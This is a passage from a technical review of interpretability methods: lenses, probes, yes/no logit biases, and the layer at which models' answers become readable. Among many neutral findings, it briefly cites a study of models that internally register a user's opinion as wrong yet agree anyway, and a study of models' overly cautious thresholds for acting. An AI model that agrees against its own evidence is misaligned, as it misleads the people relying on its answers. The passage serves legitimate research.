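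A small model produced almost exactly this pattern, with Yes in place of No. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 candidate conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the other half contained a single edit that broke the inference. The model answered YES every time. The leans in its final logits were all positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The researchers then fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

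Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average lean very close to zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the order of the cases stayed largely the same. The offset also changed with the phrasing of the question, the answer words and the order of the options. Across 90 such combinations in five models, accuracy fell as the average lean moved away from zero, while the AUC changed much less.

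These leans come from the last layer, where zero is the threshold if the model must choose between two tokens and picks the higher-scoring one. A middle layer has no such rule, so there is even less reason to expect zero to separate Yes cases from No cases there.

Changing the threshold between two answers cannot correct leans that are in the wrong order. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so Laubrock measured sensitivity from the log-odds of the two answer words. For Qwen3 8B after post-training, d' on newspaper articles was −1.01, meaning that human texts tended to get a stronger lean towards "AI" than AI texts did. A constant preference for one word shifts all leans equally without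 changing their order, so it cannot produce a negative d'. Some property of the texts must have shifted the leans in the wrong direction.

### What else moves a lean

The simplest cause of a misleading lean is a constant bias toward one word at a given layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track the predictions of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, across its layers as it labelled the sentiment of short texts. On average, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" until the last layer. A researcher who looked at a single text in a middle layer could easily have mistaken that lead for the model's decision.

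Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens's bias towards some tokens makes its readouts unlike a rational agent's beliefs, which should not move in a direction an observer can predict. If a lens always gives No too low a probability at layer 12, an observer can predict that No will gain probability by the last layer, so that gain can't count as the model revising a belief in response to evidence.

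Models have such preferences in their answers as well. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) put moral questions to eight models in six languages and asked each one both ways, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Every combination of model and language favoured no. On average, this preference lowered the share of replies that affirmed the judgment named in the question by 11 percentage points. On a different test, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a strong bias towards yes in some models and towards no in others, so no single correction can be subtracted in every case.

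Token frequency matters most in the early layers. In GPT-2, the bias in the last step tracks how common each token is, so common words can rank well without any evidence. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked words at the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of those early choices. The tuned lens may contribute to this, because a lens with little information does best by predicting common words, but Gupta and colleagues ran checks that they believe rule this out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens settled later than common ones in all five Pythia models it tested, with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the delay was seven layers with the logit lens. If one of the two answer words is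 much more common in a model's training text, part of an early lean toward it may reflect only its frequency.

Normalization affects the size of a lean. When the final normalization divides by the root mean square and adds no constant, a logit depends on the vector's direction and not on its length, as *READ* (2026) explains. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes this as scaling everything the layers have added by the same factor. Suppose the vector is (4, 2, 0, 0), and the rows of W_U for Yes and No pick out the first two numbers. The root mean square is 2.24, so the lean is (4 − 2) / 2.24, or 0.89. If the next layer adds 8 to the third number, the root mean square grows to 4.58 and the lean falls to 0.44, even though neither answer's logit uses the third number except through the normalization. This rescaling can't flip the lean's sign, but it can shrink the lean, so a smaller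 lean doesn't show that the model has become less sure.

The choice of spelling variants can flip the sign of the yes/no lean. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 6, "yes" has a logit of 0, and "No" and "no" both have 4. Averaging the logits gives 3 for Yes and 4 for No, a lean of −1. Adding the probabilities and converting back to logits gives a lean of about +1.3, because the unlikely variant "yes" no longer lowers the score for its group. But when two options begin with the same token, adding can count that token more than once. *Scoring the Wrong Question* reports a case in which this gave a total "probability" of 4.985.

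An answer can also appear in another language, as 是 instead of Yes, and when the lens is fitted, the language depends partly on the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same vectors. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 first at the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. On Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens of the two lenses differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language. A lean that counts only English words could therefore change with the text used to fit the lens.

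### Affirmative words rise first

*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, 2026) shows how several of these effects can be mixed together. Lee and Yoshinaga tracked True and False through the layers of six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models 6,084 factual statements on six subjects, such as cities and scientific facts, and told them to answer with exactly one word, True or False. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score six words: True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect. They averaged each word's logits over its variants in capitalization and spacing.

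The affirmative words tended to rise in the ranking earlier than the negative ones, whether or not the statement was true, so an early lead for True was weak evidence of the verdict. When the model answered correctly, the winning word later moved well ahead of its opposite. The gap stayed narrower for wrong answers, and the losing word's rank varied more between statements.

Lee and Yoshinaga conclude that the models default to affirmation and need extra depth to suppress it. The rankings fit that explanation, but also others. True may be the more common token, or the logit lens may favour it in those layers. The prompt also always names True before False, and some models favour an option because of its place in the list. Reversing the order would help separate these possibilities.

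The scores did contain information about whether a statement was true. Lee and Yoshinaga trained a small neural network on the six scores from successive layers and tested it on subjects left out of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network classified 90.7% of statements correctly, against 90.0% for the model's own answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 73.9% and 50.8%. Like the model that always answered YES, the smaller model answers at about chance even though its logits can separate many of the true statements from the false ones. But the network learned from labelled statements and combined scores from many layers, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model had settled on an answer at any one layer.

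### Splitting a lean into features

A token's logit can rise for reasons unrelated to the question. "No" also opens "No. 7", and it is an ordinary word in Spanish and Italian. All of these uses share one row of W_U, so the logit doesn't show which of them raised it.

The Sparse Readout Prism of He and colleagues divides such a score into parts. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each item from a few reusable pieces, on the rows of W_U. Each row becomes an average row, plus a weighted sum of directions called features, plus a small remainder. Let d_i be the direction of feature i, let a_i(Yes) and a_i(No) be its weights in the two rows, and let h̃ be the vector after the lens has corrected and normalized it. Then

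L = Σ_i [a_i(Yes) − a_i(No)] (h̃ · d_i) + remainder

The average row cancels out because both words share it. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the lean, in logits.

He and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". At the output of Qwen3.5-2B, "bug" leads "insect" by 20.37 logits. The features account for 20.43 of this and the remainder for −0.06, and features related to software defects contribute the most. The method could also help distinguish a verdict from a polite opening in a yes/no lean. A lead that comes from a feature Yes shares with "Sure" and "Okay" is weaker evidence of a verdict than one from a feature it shares with "True" and "Correct".

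Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the features without the remainder gave the correct sign 92.6% of the time. They were less reliable for size. Depending on the model, 72% to 81% of the differences had both the right sign and an error below half their true size. In a separate test, the contributions of eight features per sense identified the intended meaning of ambiguous words with about 90% accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when the researchers shuffled the training labels.

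The features can also show that two lenses agree even when they print different words. At the layer where one lens gave "London" and the other 伦敦, the top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most on 75%. The method explains only the lens's score. Separate training runs can divide the same score differently, so the features are not fixed parts of the model.

### Controls for a yes/no lean

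A constant preference for one answer cancels out when researchers compare positive and negative cases at the same layer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes this comparison for prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion. At each layer, it subtracts the average lean when the model agreed with the user from the average lean when it disagreed. It then shuffles the labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

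The negative cases have to match the positive ones closely, or the lean may separate them by an irrelevant difference. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a probe on their logic task. When they removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, because many false conclusions were less plausible sentences. For pairs in which the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. Those pairs are much better evidence that the model had checked the inference.

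Matching requires questions with known answers, and these should include unrelated questions whose correct answer is No. If an intervention also raises Yes on those, it has probably shifted a general preference toward Yes. This is a particular concern when researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the insertion.

Reversing a question's wording separates a model's preference for the word No from its reluctance to act. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored the evidence for each action from −3 to 3 by a fixed rule, and measured each model's threshold as the score at which it was equally likely to answer Yes or No. They then asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that No now meant going ahead. If t is the model's real threshold for acting and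 b is its preference for the word No, the measured threshold is t + b with the first wording and t − b with the second. For example, measured thresholds of 4 and −2 give t = 1 and b = 3. In four of the 16 models tested, b was between 3 and 4 and t was within one unit of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word No. The other twelve remained cautious after the correction.

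The reversed question should name the opposite judgment, not just add a negation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids questions of the form "don't you agree" because a yes to them is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues found that with plain questions, the opening yes or no conflicted with the sentence that followed it in 3.3% of replies. With questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the figure was 31.3% under a fixed rule for reading yes and no.

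Any two-way score should appear with the answer words' ranks in the full vocabulary and their total probability. Laubrock marks conditions where that total was below 30%.

The threshold has to come from separate data, because one chosen on the test cases will look more accurate than it is. It is also specific to one lens, one layer and one wording. Villuri and colleagues found that a threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the offset from prompts with no real content gave only 56% accuracy. Splitting the leans at their median worked as well as a fitted threshold and needed no labels, but it relies on knowing that half of the answers should be Yes. Researchers should also choose the layer on separate data, since the best of 30 layers will look good partly by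 luck.

### The output is a ranking too

The last layer also produces only scores, so one could object that if ranking Yes above No is not a decision at layer 20, it can't be one at the output either.

The output is different because the software acts on it. It takes the highest-scoring token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text, where every later pass can use it. If the last layer produced the logits 9, 8, 3 and 1 from the first example, random sampling would yield Yes about once in 550 tries. The same logits at a middle layer would not produce a token, because no sampling takes place there. The objection has some force when the probabilities are close. A model that gives Yes 55% and No 45% at the output will answer No almost half the time under random sampling, and it would be a stretch to call that a decision. Many current models put far more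 of the probability on a single first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured an average probability of 99.5% for the top choice in Gemma4-31B-it.

A middle layer's scores also differ from the output's because more layers follow. Those layers receive the whole vector rather than the ranking, so they can use parts of it that the rows for Yes and No don't pick up. *PatchLens* points out that they may also overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a 28-layer model that was told not to use a certain word. Up to layer 21, the logit lens gave the word a probability near zero, both in runs where the model obeyed and in runs where it failed. The two groups diverged only in the last layers, where the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in the successful runs but kept rising in the failures.

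Even at the output, the lean between two tokens may not determine the reply. When Villuri and colleagues restricted Qwen3-8B to YES or NO, it was right 94.3% of the time. When it could write freely, it was right 84.8% of the time, and 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word. The first token can matter even less when a long answer follows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced Gemma4-31B-it to begin with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn, and the share of correct final answers hardly changed.

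## The depth at which an answer becomes readable

An answer's onset depth is the first layer at which it meets a stated criterion for being readable. Researchers report it as a layer number or as a relative depth, which is the layer's position as a percentage of the model's total layers. They use at least five criteria, which can give five different onset depths for the same model and question.

### Five criteria for one answer

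Suppose a model with 40 layers completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher reads the last position with the logit lens. "Paris" ranks about 600th at layer 14, enters the top ten at layer 18 and ranks first at layer 20. "France" overtakes it at layer 22, but "Paris" is first again from layer 26 to the end. These numbers are invented, but researchers use all the criteria in the table.

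| Criterion | Onset in the example | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on the layer's vectors detects the answer | Layer 10 | 25% |
| The answer's score has an AUC above chance | Layer 14 | 35% |
| The answer enters the top ten | Layer 18 | 45% |
| Changing the vector at "France" stops changing the answer | Layer 22 | 55% |
| The answer ranks first here and at every later layer | Layer 26 | 65% |

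The two rank criteria differ because a token can reach the top of the list and then lose its place. Noise at a single layer can also make the first entry into the top ten come earlier, or delay lasting first place if that layer is near the end.

An AUC compares scores across many questions, so it can detect an answer that is too far down the list for a reader to notice. At layer 14, "Paris" ranks only 600th for this prompt. But if it typically ranks 5,000th on questions about other capitals, its score already separates the France questions from the rest. Whether an AUC counts as above chance also depends on the sample size, since with enough questions even 0.52 is distinguishable from 0.5. A score can also separate the cases in the wrong direction, as one model's leans did in Laubrock's test on German newspaper articles. The AUC is then below 0.5, so a search for values above chance finds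 no onset. A probe avoids this problem because it learns the direction from the labels.

A probe usually gives the earliest depth at which an answer can be read. A lens measures a yes/no lean, or any other difference between two tokens, along a fixed direction, whereas a linear probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the cases. Because the probe could learn the lens's direction, the best linear probe separates the cases at least as well as the lens does, given enough training data and ignoring normalization. But a probe that succeeds at layer 10 may have detected "France" rather than "Paris", because the two always occur together in a set of questions about capitals.

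The result of the intervention criterion depends on which token position the researcher intervenes on. Replacing the vector at "France" with one from a sentence about Italy changes the answer to "Rome" only in layers before the information about the country has reached the last position. At the last position, a replacement has little effect in early layers but changes the answer in late ones. The layer after which interventions no longer change the answer is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states the position.

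The onset also depends on the lens. On the France prompt, the tuned lens would probably rank "Paris" first well before layer 26, because it is trained to predict the model's output, while the Jacobian lens would be more likely to show "France" or "capital" at intermediate layers. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens often showed intermediate concepts that the logit lens missed. The logit lens began to show useful ones at about 62%, and all three lenses converged in the last few layers. An onset measured with the logit lens can therefore be about 20 percentage points of depth later than one measured with the Jacobian lens on the same vectors.

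The size of that gap depends on the content. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" in the layers below.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the depths at which the Jacobian lens shows anything coherent. They read 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and renumbered them from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. Before about 38%, they found little readable content. From there to about 92%, the readouts held abstract content that persisted across tokens, and after that they switched to the model's prediction for the next token. When a prompt told the model to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the readouts until the final few layers. So did "halfway"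 and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The bands first appear in a comparison of the lens's own directions. For each pair of layers, the researchers measured whether tokens with similar J-lens vectors at one layer also had similar vectors at the other. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short final stretch. Four further statistics put the boundaries in about the same places:

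- Next-token accuracy is how often one of the lens's top tokens matches the model's own first choice for the next token. It stays near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly across the middle and jumps in the last few.
- Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest. It is near zero for the first third, which is what random noise with a bell-shaped distribution would give, then rises, and falls again near the end.
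- Autocorrelation is how often the top token at one position is also the top token a few positions later, compared with shuffled positions. It is high only in the middle band. A word about the topic can stay on top for many positions, but the next token keeps changing.
- Effective dimensionality is the share of the stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. It is small in the early layers, where the vectors crowd into a small subspace, then rises sharply at the first boundary and a little more at the second.

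The figures of 38% and 92% are approximate. With 25 layers sampled, neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual. The researchers also call their placement of the upper boundary somewhat post hoc, because they have no principled definition of where intermediate content ends and output preparation begins. All four statistics come from the Jacobian lens, so the lower boundary could also appear if the lens simply failed in early layers.

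*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proposals for dividing a model's layers into stages. Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed four stages: joining tokens into meaningful units, building features, combining those features into candidate predictions, and suppressing whatever is irrelevant to the final choice. Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2025) proposed three, in which the model mixes in context, compresses it and then refines it for the task. Both accounts describe what layers do on average over a lot of text, so they give only a rough idea of the layer at which a particular answer will appear.

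### Ambiguous inputs settle near the first boundary

One experiment tested the 38% boundary without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues draw on global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. The theory predicts that the brain settles abruptly on one interpretation of an ambiguous input as that input becomes available for report. They looked for something similar in Sonnet 4.5 by giving it a word halfway between two countries.

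A token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and raised α from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer they then measured where the resulting vector h lay between the vectors for the two pure inputs, h_B and h_A:

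s = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

This share, s, is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, s changed smoothly with the mixture, so an input that was 40% A gave an s of about 0.4. From about 38% of the depth onward, s stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of α.

An average near the middle could hide a split, with some sentences going to A and others to B, so the researchers looked at single trials at the most ambiguous mixture. In early layers, most trials lay near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the part of the vector along the two countries' J-lens directions lay near 0 or 1 in most trials, while the rest of the vector often remained in between. In later layers, the rest of the vector had split as well.

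Since s does not use the Jacobian lens, this is good evidence that something changes in the model near the first boundary. The change spans several layers, though, as the range of α over which s climbs from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth. The lens also ranked unmixed country names highly some way before 38%, so it can read some content in the early band. The experiment also concerns a word in the input, and identifying which country a sentence mentions is much simpler than working out the answer to a question about it.

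### 21, 42, 49

Arithmetic gives a clearer view of answers that the model has to work out. The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" requires two intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. Gurnee and colleagues gave it to Claude Opus 4.5 and tracked all three numbers in the Jacobian lens at the last position. The numbers were absent for roughly the first third of the model, then climbed the ranking together. They separated at around 71% of the depth, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

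With a loose criterion, such as ranking in the top few hundred tokens, the three numbers might become readable at nearly the same layer. We can see the order of the calculation only by comparing the layers at which each number reaches first place. The early rise of 49 is poor evidence that the model had already added 7 to 42, because the vector may only have held something common to many numbers.

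Interventions gave the same order. The researchers took the average vector over prompts where the first sum was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. The answer changed to match the new sum when they did this at around 71% depth, but not at earlier or later layers. Interventions on 42 worked at around 79% depth, and those on 49 worked in the last few layers. A late change to the first sum presumably fails because the model has already used the original value.

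On Sonnet 4.5 they instead swapped the numbers' J-lens directions. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely. These are the correct results for the new number (63 + 7 = 70 and 63 × 2 + 7 = 133). Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition, 4 + 17, in a form that these directions don't capture.

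### Answers arriving in open models

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured onset without using the vocabulary. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers, which were countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer to get the answer's centroid. A test question counts as readable at a layer if its vector lies nearer to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give than to any other centroid of the same kind. The test questions were about different people, towns and films from the training questions.

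In every model, the share of questions with readable answers jumped within one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. Rana defines the onset as the first layer where the share is at least halfway from chance to its peak. A looser criterion would put the onset earlier. Before the jump, the centroids identified 20% to 55% of answers, compared with 6% to 8% when Rana shuffled the answers and 11% to 18% for a method that used only the spelling of the question.

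A centroid could just be the direction for writing the answer's name. To test this, Rana removed from every vector its component along the unembedding rows for all the answer names, after allowing for the scale of the final normalization. The logit lens would then give each of those names a logit of zero. The centroids still identified 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at 90% of the depth. They also worked across different kinds of question. For example, a country's centroid built from questions about citizenship worked for questions about towns and films. This makes it much less likely that a trained readout has only learned to recognise the question.

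*The Hard Decision Layer* applies the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and ranks the option letters at each layer. The "hard decision layer" is the layer where the model's final choice rises most in rank, on average.

| Study | Model | Onset layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana, centroids | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
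| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| *The Hard Decision Layer*, option letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| | Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| | Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% |

Any curve has a largest step, so some layer will meet this definition even if accuracy rises gradually. The result is interesting because the step is large and falls in a consistent place. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the accuracy of Qwen's top-ranked option rose from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25, and the final layer was no more accurate. Llama's accuracy rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 and reached 80% by the final layer, so many of its answers were not yet settled when the step occurred.

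The layer stayed the same across most datasets, whether questions had three, four or five options, and after fine-tuning. The exception was SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the largest step came at layer 23 in Llama and layer 33 in Granite. After fine-tuning, Llama's largest step on SuperGPQA was back at layer 18. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions, and the steps on SuperGPQA were small, so noise may explain the shift.

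Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the depths they report for it differ by nine percentage points. They used different lenses and criteria, but they also looked for different things to become readable, and an option letter means nothing until the model has connected it with the option's content. Rana cites a 2026 study by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, who found that models select the winning option by its content before they bind it to a letter, so a lens that follows only A, B, C and D would miss the earlier choice.

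The paper also suggests that the choice occurs at shallower depths in larger models, because it occurs at the earliest layer in the largest model tested and the latest in the smallest. Four models from different families are weak evidence for this. In Rana's results, the two Llama models fit the pattern, but the onset in Gemma, the largest model, comes well after that in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Harder questions

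If a model needs more steps for a harder question, the answer should become readable at a later layer. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories. In the simplest kind, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "daughter" or "uncle". They read the last position with the logit lens in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters.

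The first measure was the total probability the lens gave to all 14 family-relation words, which shows when it becomes readable that a family relation comes next, whether or not it is the right one. In every model, this total became very high around two-thirds of the way through the layers. The exact depth varied between model families, with Phi-4 the earliest and the Qwen2.5 models the latest.

In the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models), accuracy for the correct word began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. In most smaller models it began to rise at the same layer for all lengths, but those models did the task badly, so their results are weak evidence about how depth relates to difficulty.

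Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story and then restored the original vector at a single layer and position. In longer stories, restoring it at the changed word stopped working at earlier layers, which means the information had moved to other positions sooner. So with a longer chain, the model can start combining the relations earlier even though the answer becomes readable later. Measuring onset depth only at the last position misses this earlier start.

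### How the cutoff sets the onset

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), "readable" means something much weaker than in the studies above. Hollowell ran 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions through Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers. For each emotion and layer, he averaged the model's vectors over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. He then applied the logit lens to the result and recorded the rank of the emotion's word among 256,000 tokens.

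The median rank was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22. It fell to 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. Hollowell's criterion was a median below 10,000, which puts the onset at layer 23, exactly halfway through the model.

Any cutoff from about 5,500 to 20,000 gives the same onset layer as 10,000, because the drop is so steep. A cutoff of 5,000 moves the onset to layer 24, and a cutoff of 1,000 moves it later still. By the top-ten standard that most lens studies use, the emotion words were still far from readable at layer 24. A looser criterion, such as "better than chance", could well put the onset much earlier. The typical emotion word already outscored about 92% of the vocabulary at layer 21, where Hollowell calls it unreadable, although some of that may be the ordinary advantage of common words.

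The sudden drop at layer 23 is more informative than the onset. It came one layer after the sharpest change in how the emotion vectors relate to one another, which Hollowell measured without a lens. Word frequency explained only a small part of the differences in onset between emotions. Each vector is an average over many stories, so "afraid" may not become readable at layer 23 on a single frightening passage.

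### Influence before the last position

Onset studies usually read the last position, but the activity that shapes an answer may come earlier in the prompt. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that accept speech. The models were given speech from people describing a picture and had to classify each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired by choosing between two lettered options. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options to cancel any constant preference for one letter.

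Researchers looked for neurons, single units inside the multilayer perceptrons, that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other. In three of the five models that were reliable enough to study, setting the top 0.5% of these neurons to zero shifted the judgments far more than doing the same to random neurons. In the model Kimi-Audio, zeroing one such set reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" judgments, compared with 16% for random sets.

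These neurons acted mainly at positions before the last one, most strongly in the question and options that followed the recording. A readout at the last position can show their effect but not where in the prompt it arose. Sets of neurons identified from recordings also shifted the judgments when the models received only a written transcript.

On one set of recordings, trained readouts from neuron activations also separated the two groups better than the models' direct answers did, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 compared with 0.67 to 0.84. Readouts from random sets of neurons worked about as well as those from the influential ones, so information that a probe can detect may be spread widely through a model even when only a few neurons influence its answer.

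### Why the early layers look silent

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of readable content in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. These layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, because they are still doing low-level processing of the text. Or they may hold such content in a form the Jacobian lens cannot read, because the lens approximates all the computation between a layer and the output with a single averaged matrix.

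Several results favour the second explanation. In early layers, the J-lens vectors are concentrated in a small subspace, so the lens has few distinct directions to work with, regardless of what the model represents. The R-lens, which changes only the backward pass, can read some content many layers earlier than the J-lens. In Gemma-2-27B, Hollowell found much of the structure of the emotions in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The main axis of that structure already had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, though the emotion words could not be read until layer 23.

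Training can also move the onset. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the relation words became readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models. The depth hardly changed when they trained only small additions to the attention weights. The onset therefore partly reflects how closely training has aligned the middle layers with the output vocabulary.

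For answers that take some working out, it is more plausible that the answer is absent before the onset than that it is present but unreadable. Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and moved the last-position vector from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one. Before the onset, this corrected at most 1% of answers. At 90% of the depth it corrected 83% to 97%, while random moves of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. The early moves were smaller, so Rana enlarged them in Llama-3.2-1B. At the onset layer, a move of 17% of the vector's length corrected 36% of wrong answers. Before that layer, even a move of 44% corrected no more than 4%, the same as a random move. The test uses no vocabulary lens, so a badly fitted lens can't explain why the early moves failed. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overwrites anything added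 earlier, but has not tested this.

The two explanations probably apply to different content. The meaning of a word in the prompt is available from the start, so a blank readout in early layers often means that the lens has missed it. The result of several steps cannot be at the last position before the model has carried them out, although parts of it may already exist at other positions. A probe that finds the answer at a layer with a blank readout, and passes controls for the wording of the question, shows that the content is present. If the probe finds nothing, the content may still be there in a form that the probe cannot use.

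## Answers that are readable in the middle layers and lost before the output

A lens can rank the correct answer first at a middle layer even though the model goes on to output a wrong one. This doesn't establish that the model knew the answer and failed to say it, because the correct answer can lose its lead for several reasons, and it can also rank first at a middle layer through bias or chance.

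### How a lead disappears

Suppose a model has to say how many times "p" occurs in "apple". At a middle layer, the logit lens gives "2" a logit of 5, "1" a logit of 4 and "the" a logit of 1. Ignoring normalization, the later layers can remove the lead of "2" in any of these ways:

| What the later layers do | "2" | "1" | "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the correct answer | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
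| Raise a rival | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise another way of continuing | 5 | 4 | 1 + 7 = 8 | the |

Lowering the logit of "2" leaves "2" with a probability of 26%, and raising the logit of "1" leaves "2" with 27%, so probabilities alone barely show which happened. To find out, a researcher has to measure what each component adds to each logit.

When "the" becomes the top token, "2" still leads "1" by one logit, so a study that compares only the numbers would find no loss. The model might still give the right number later in the sentence. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports a similar case in a 32-layer model, on a question whose answer is 9.8. At layer 25, "9" had a probability of 22.2% with a simple prompt but only 0.3% with a question-and-answer format, where "both" had 36.5%. The paper interprets "both" as continued uncertainty, though the word could just be the start of a longer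 sentence.

Examples in the prompt can have the same effect. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave three models reviews labelled "very positive" or "very negative". The probability that the answer would begin with "very" rose from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. A lean between "positive" and "negative" at that position would compare two words that the model was unlikely to write next.

A task can also require a drop in the late layers, as in the runs of *Semantic Gravity Wells* where the model successfully avoided the forbidden word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next token normally replaces intermediate concepts in the final band of layers. The same calculation applies to yes/no answers about concepts that researchers insert into a model's activations.

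### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for late loss in prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, twelve models in all. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored about that, and most of the tuned ones reached around 40%. The base Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

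The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict the count, and tested the probes on words left out of training. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers of every model, whether or not the model's answer was right. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

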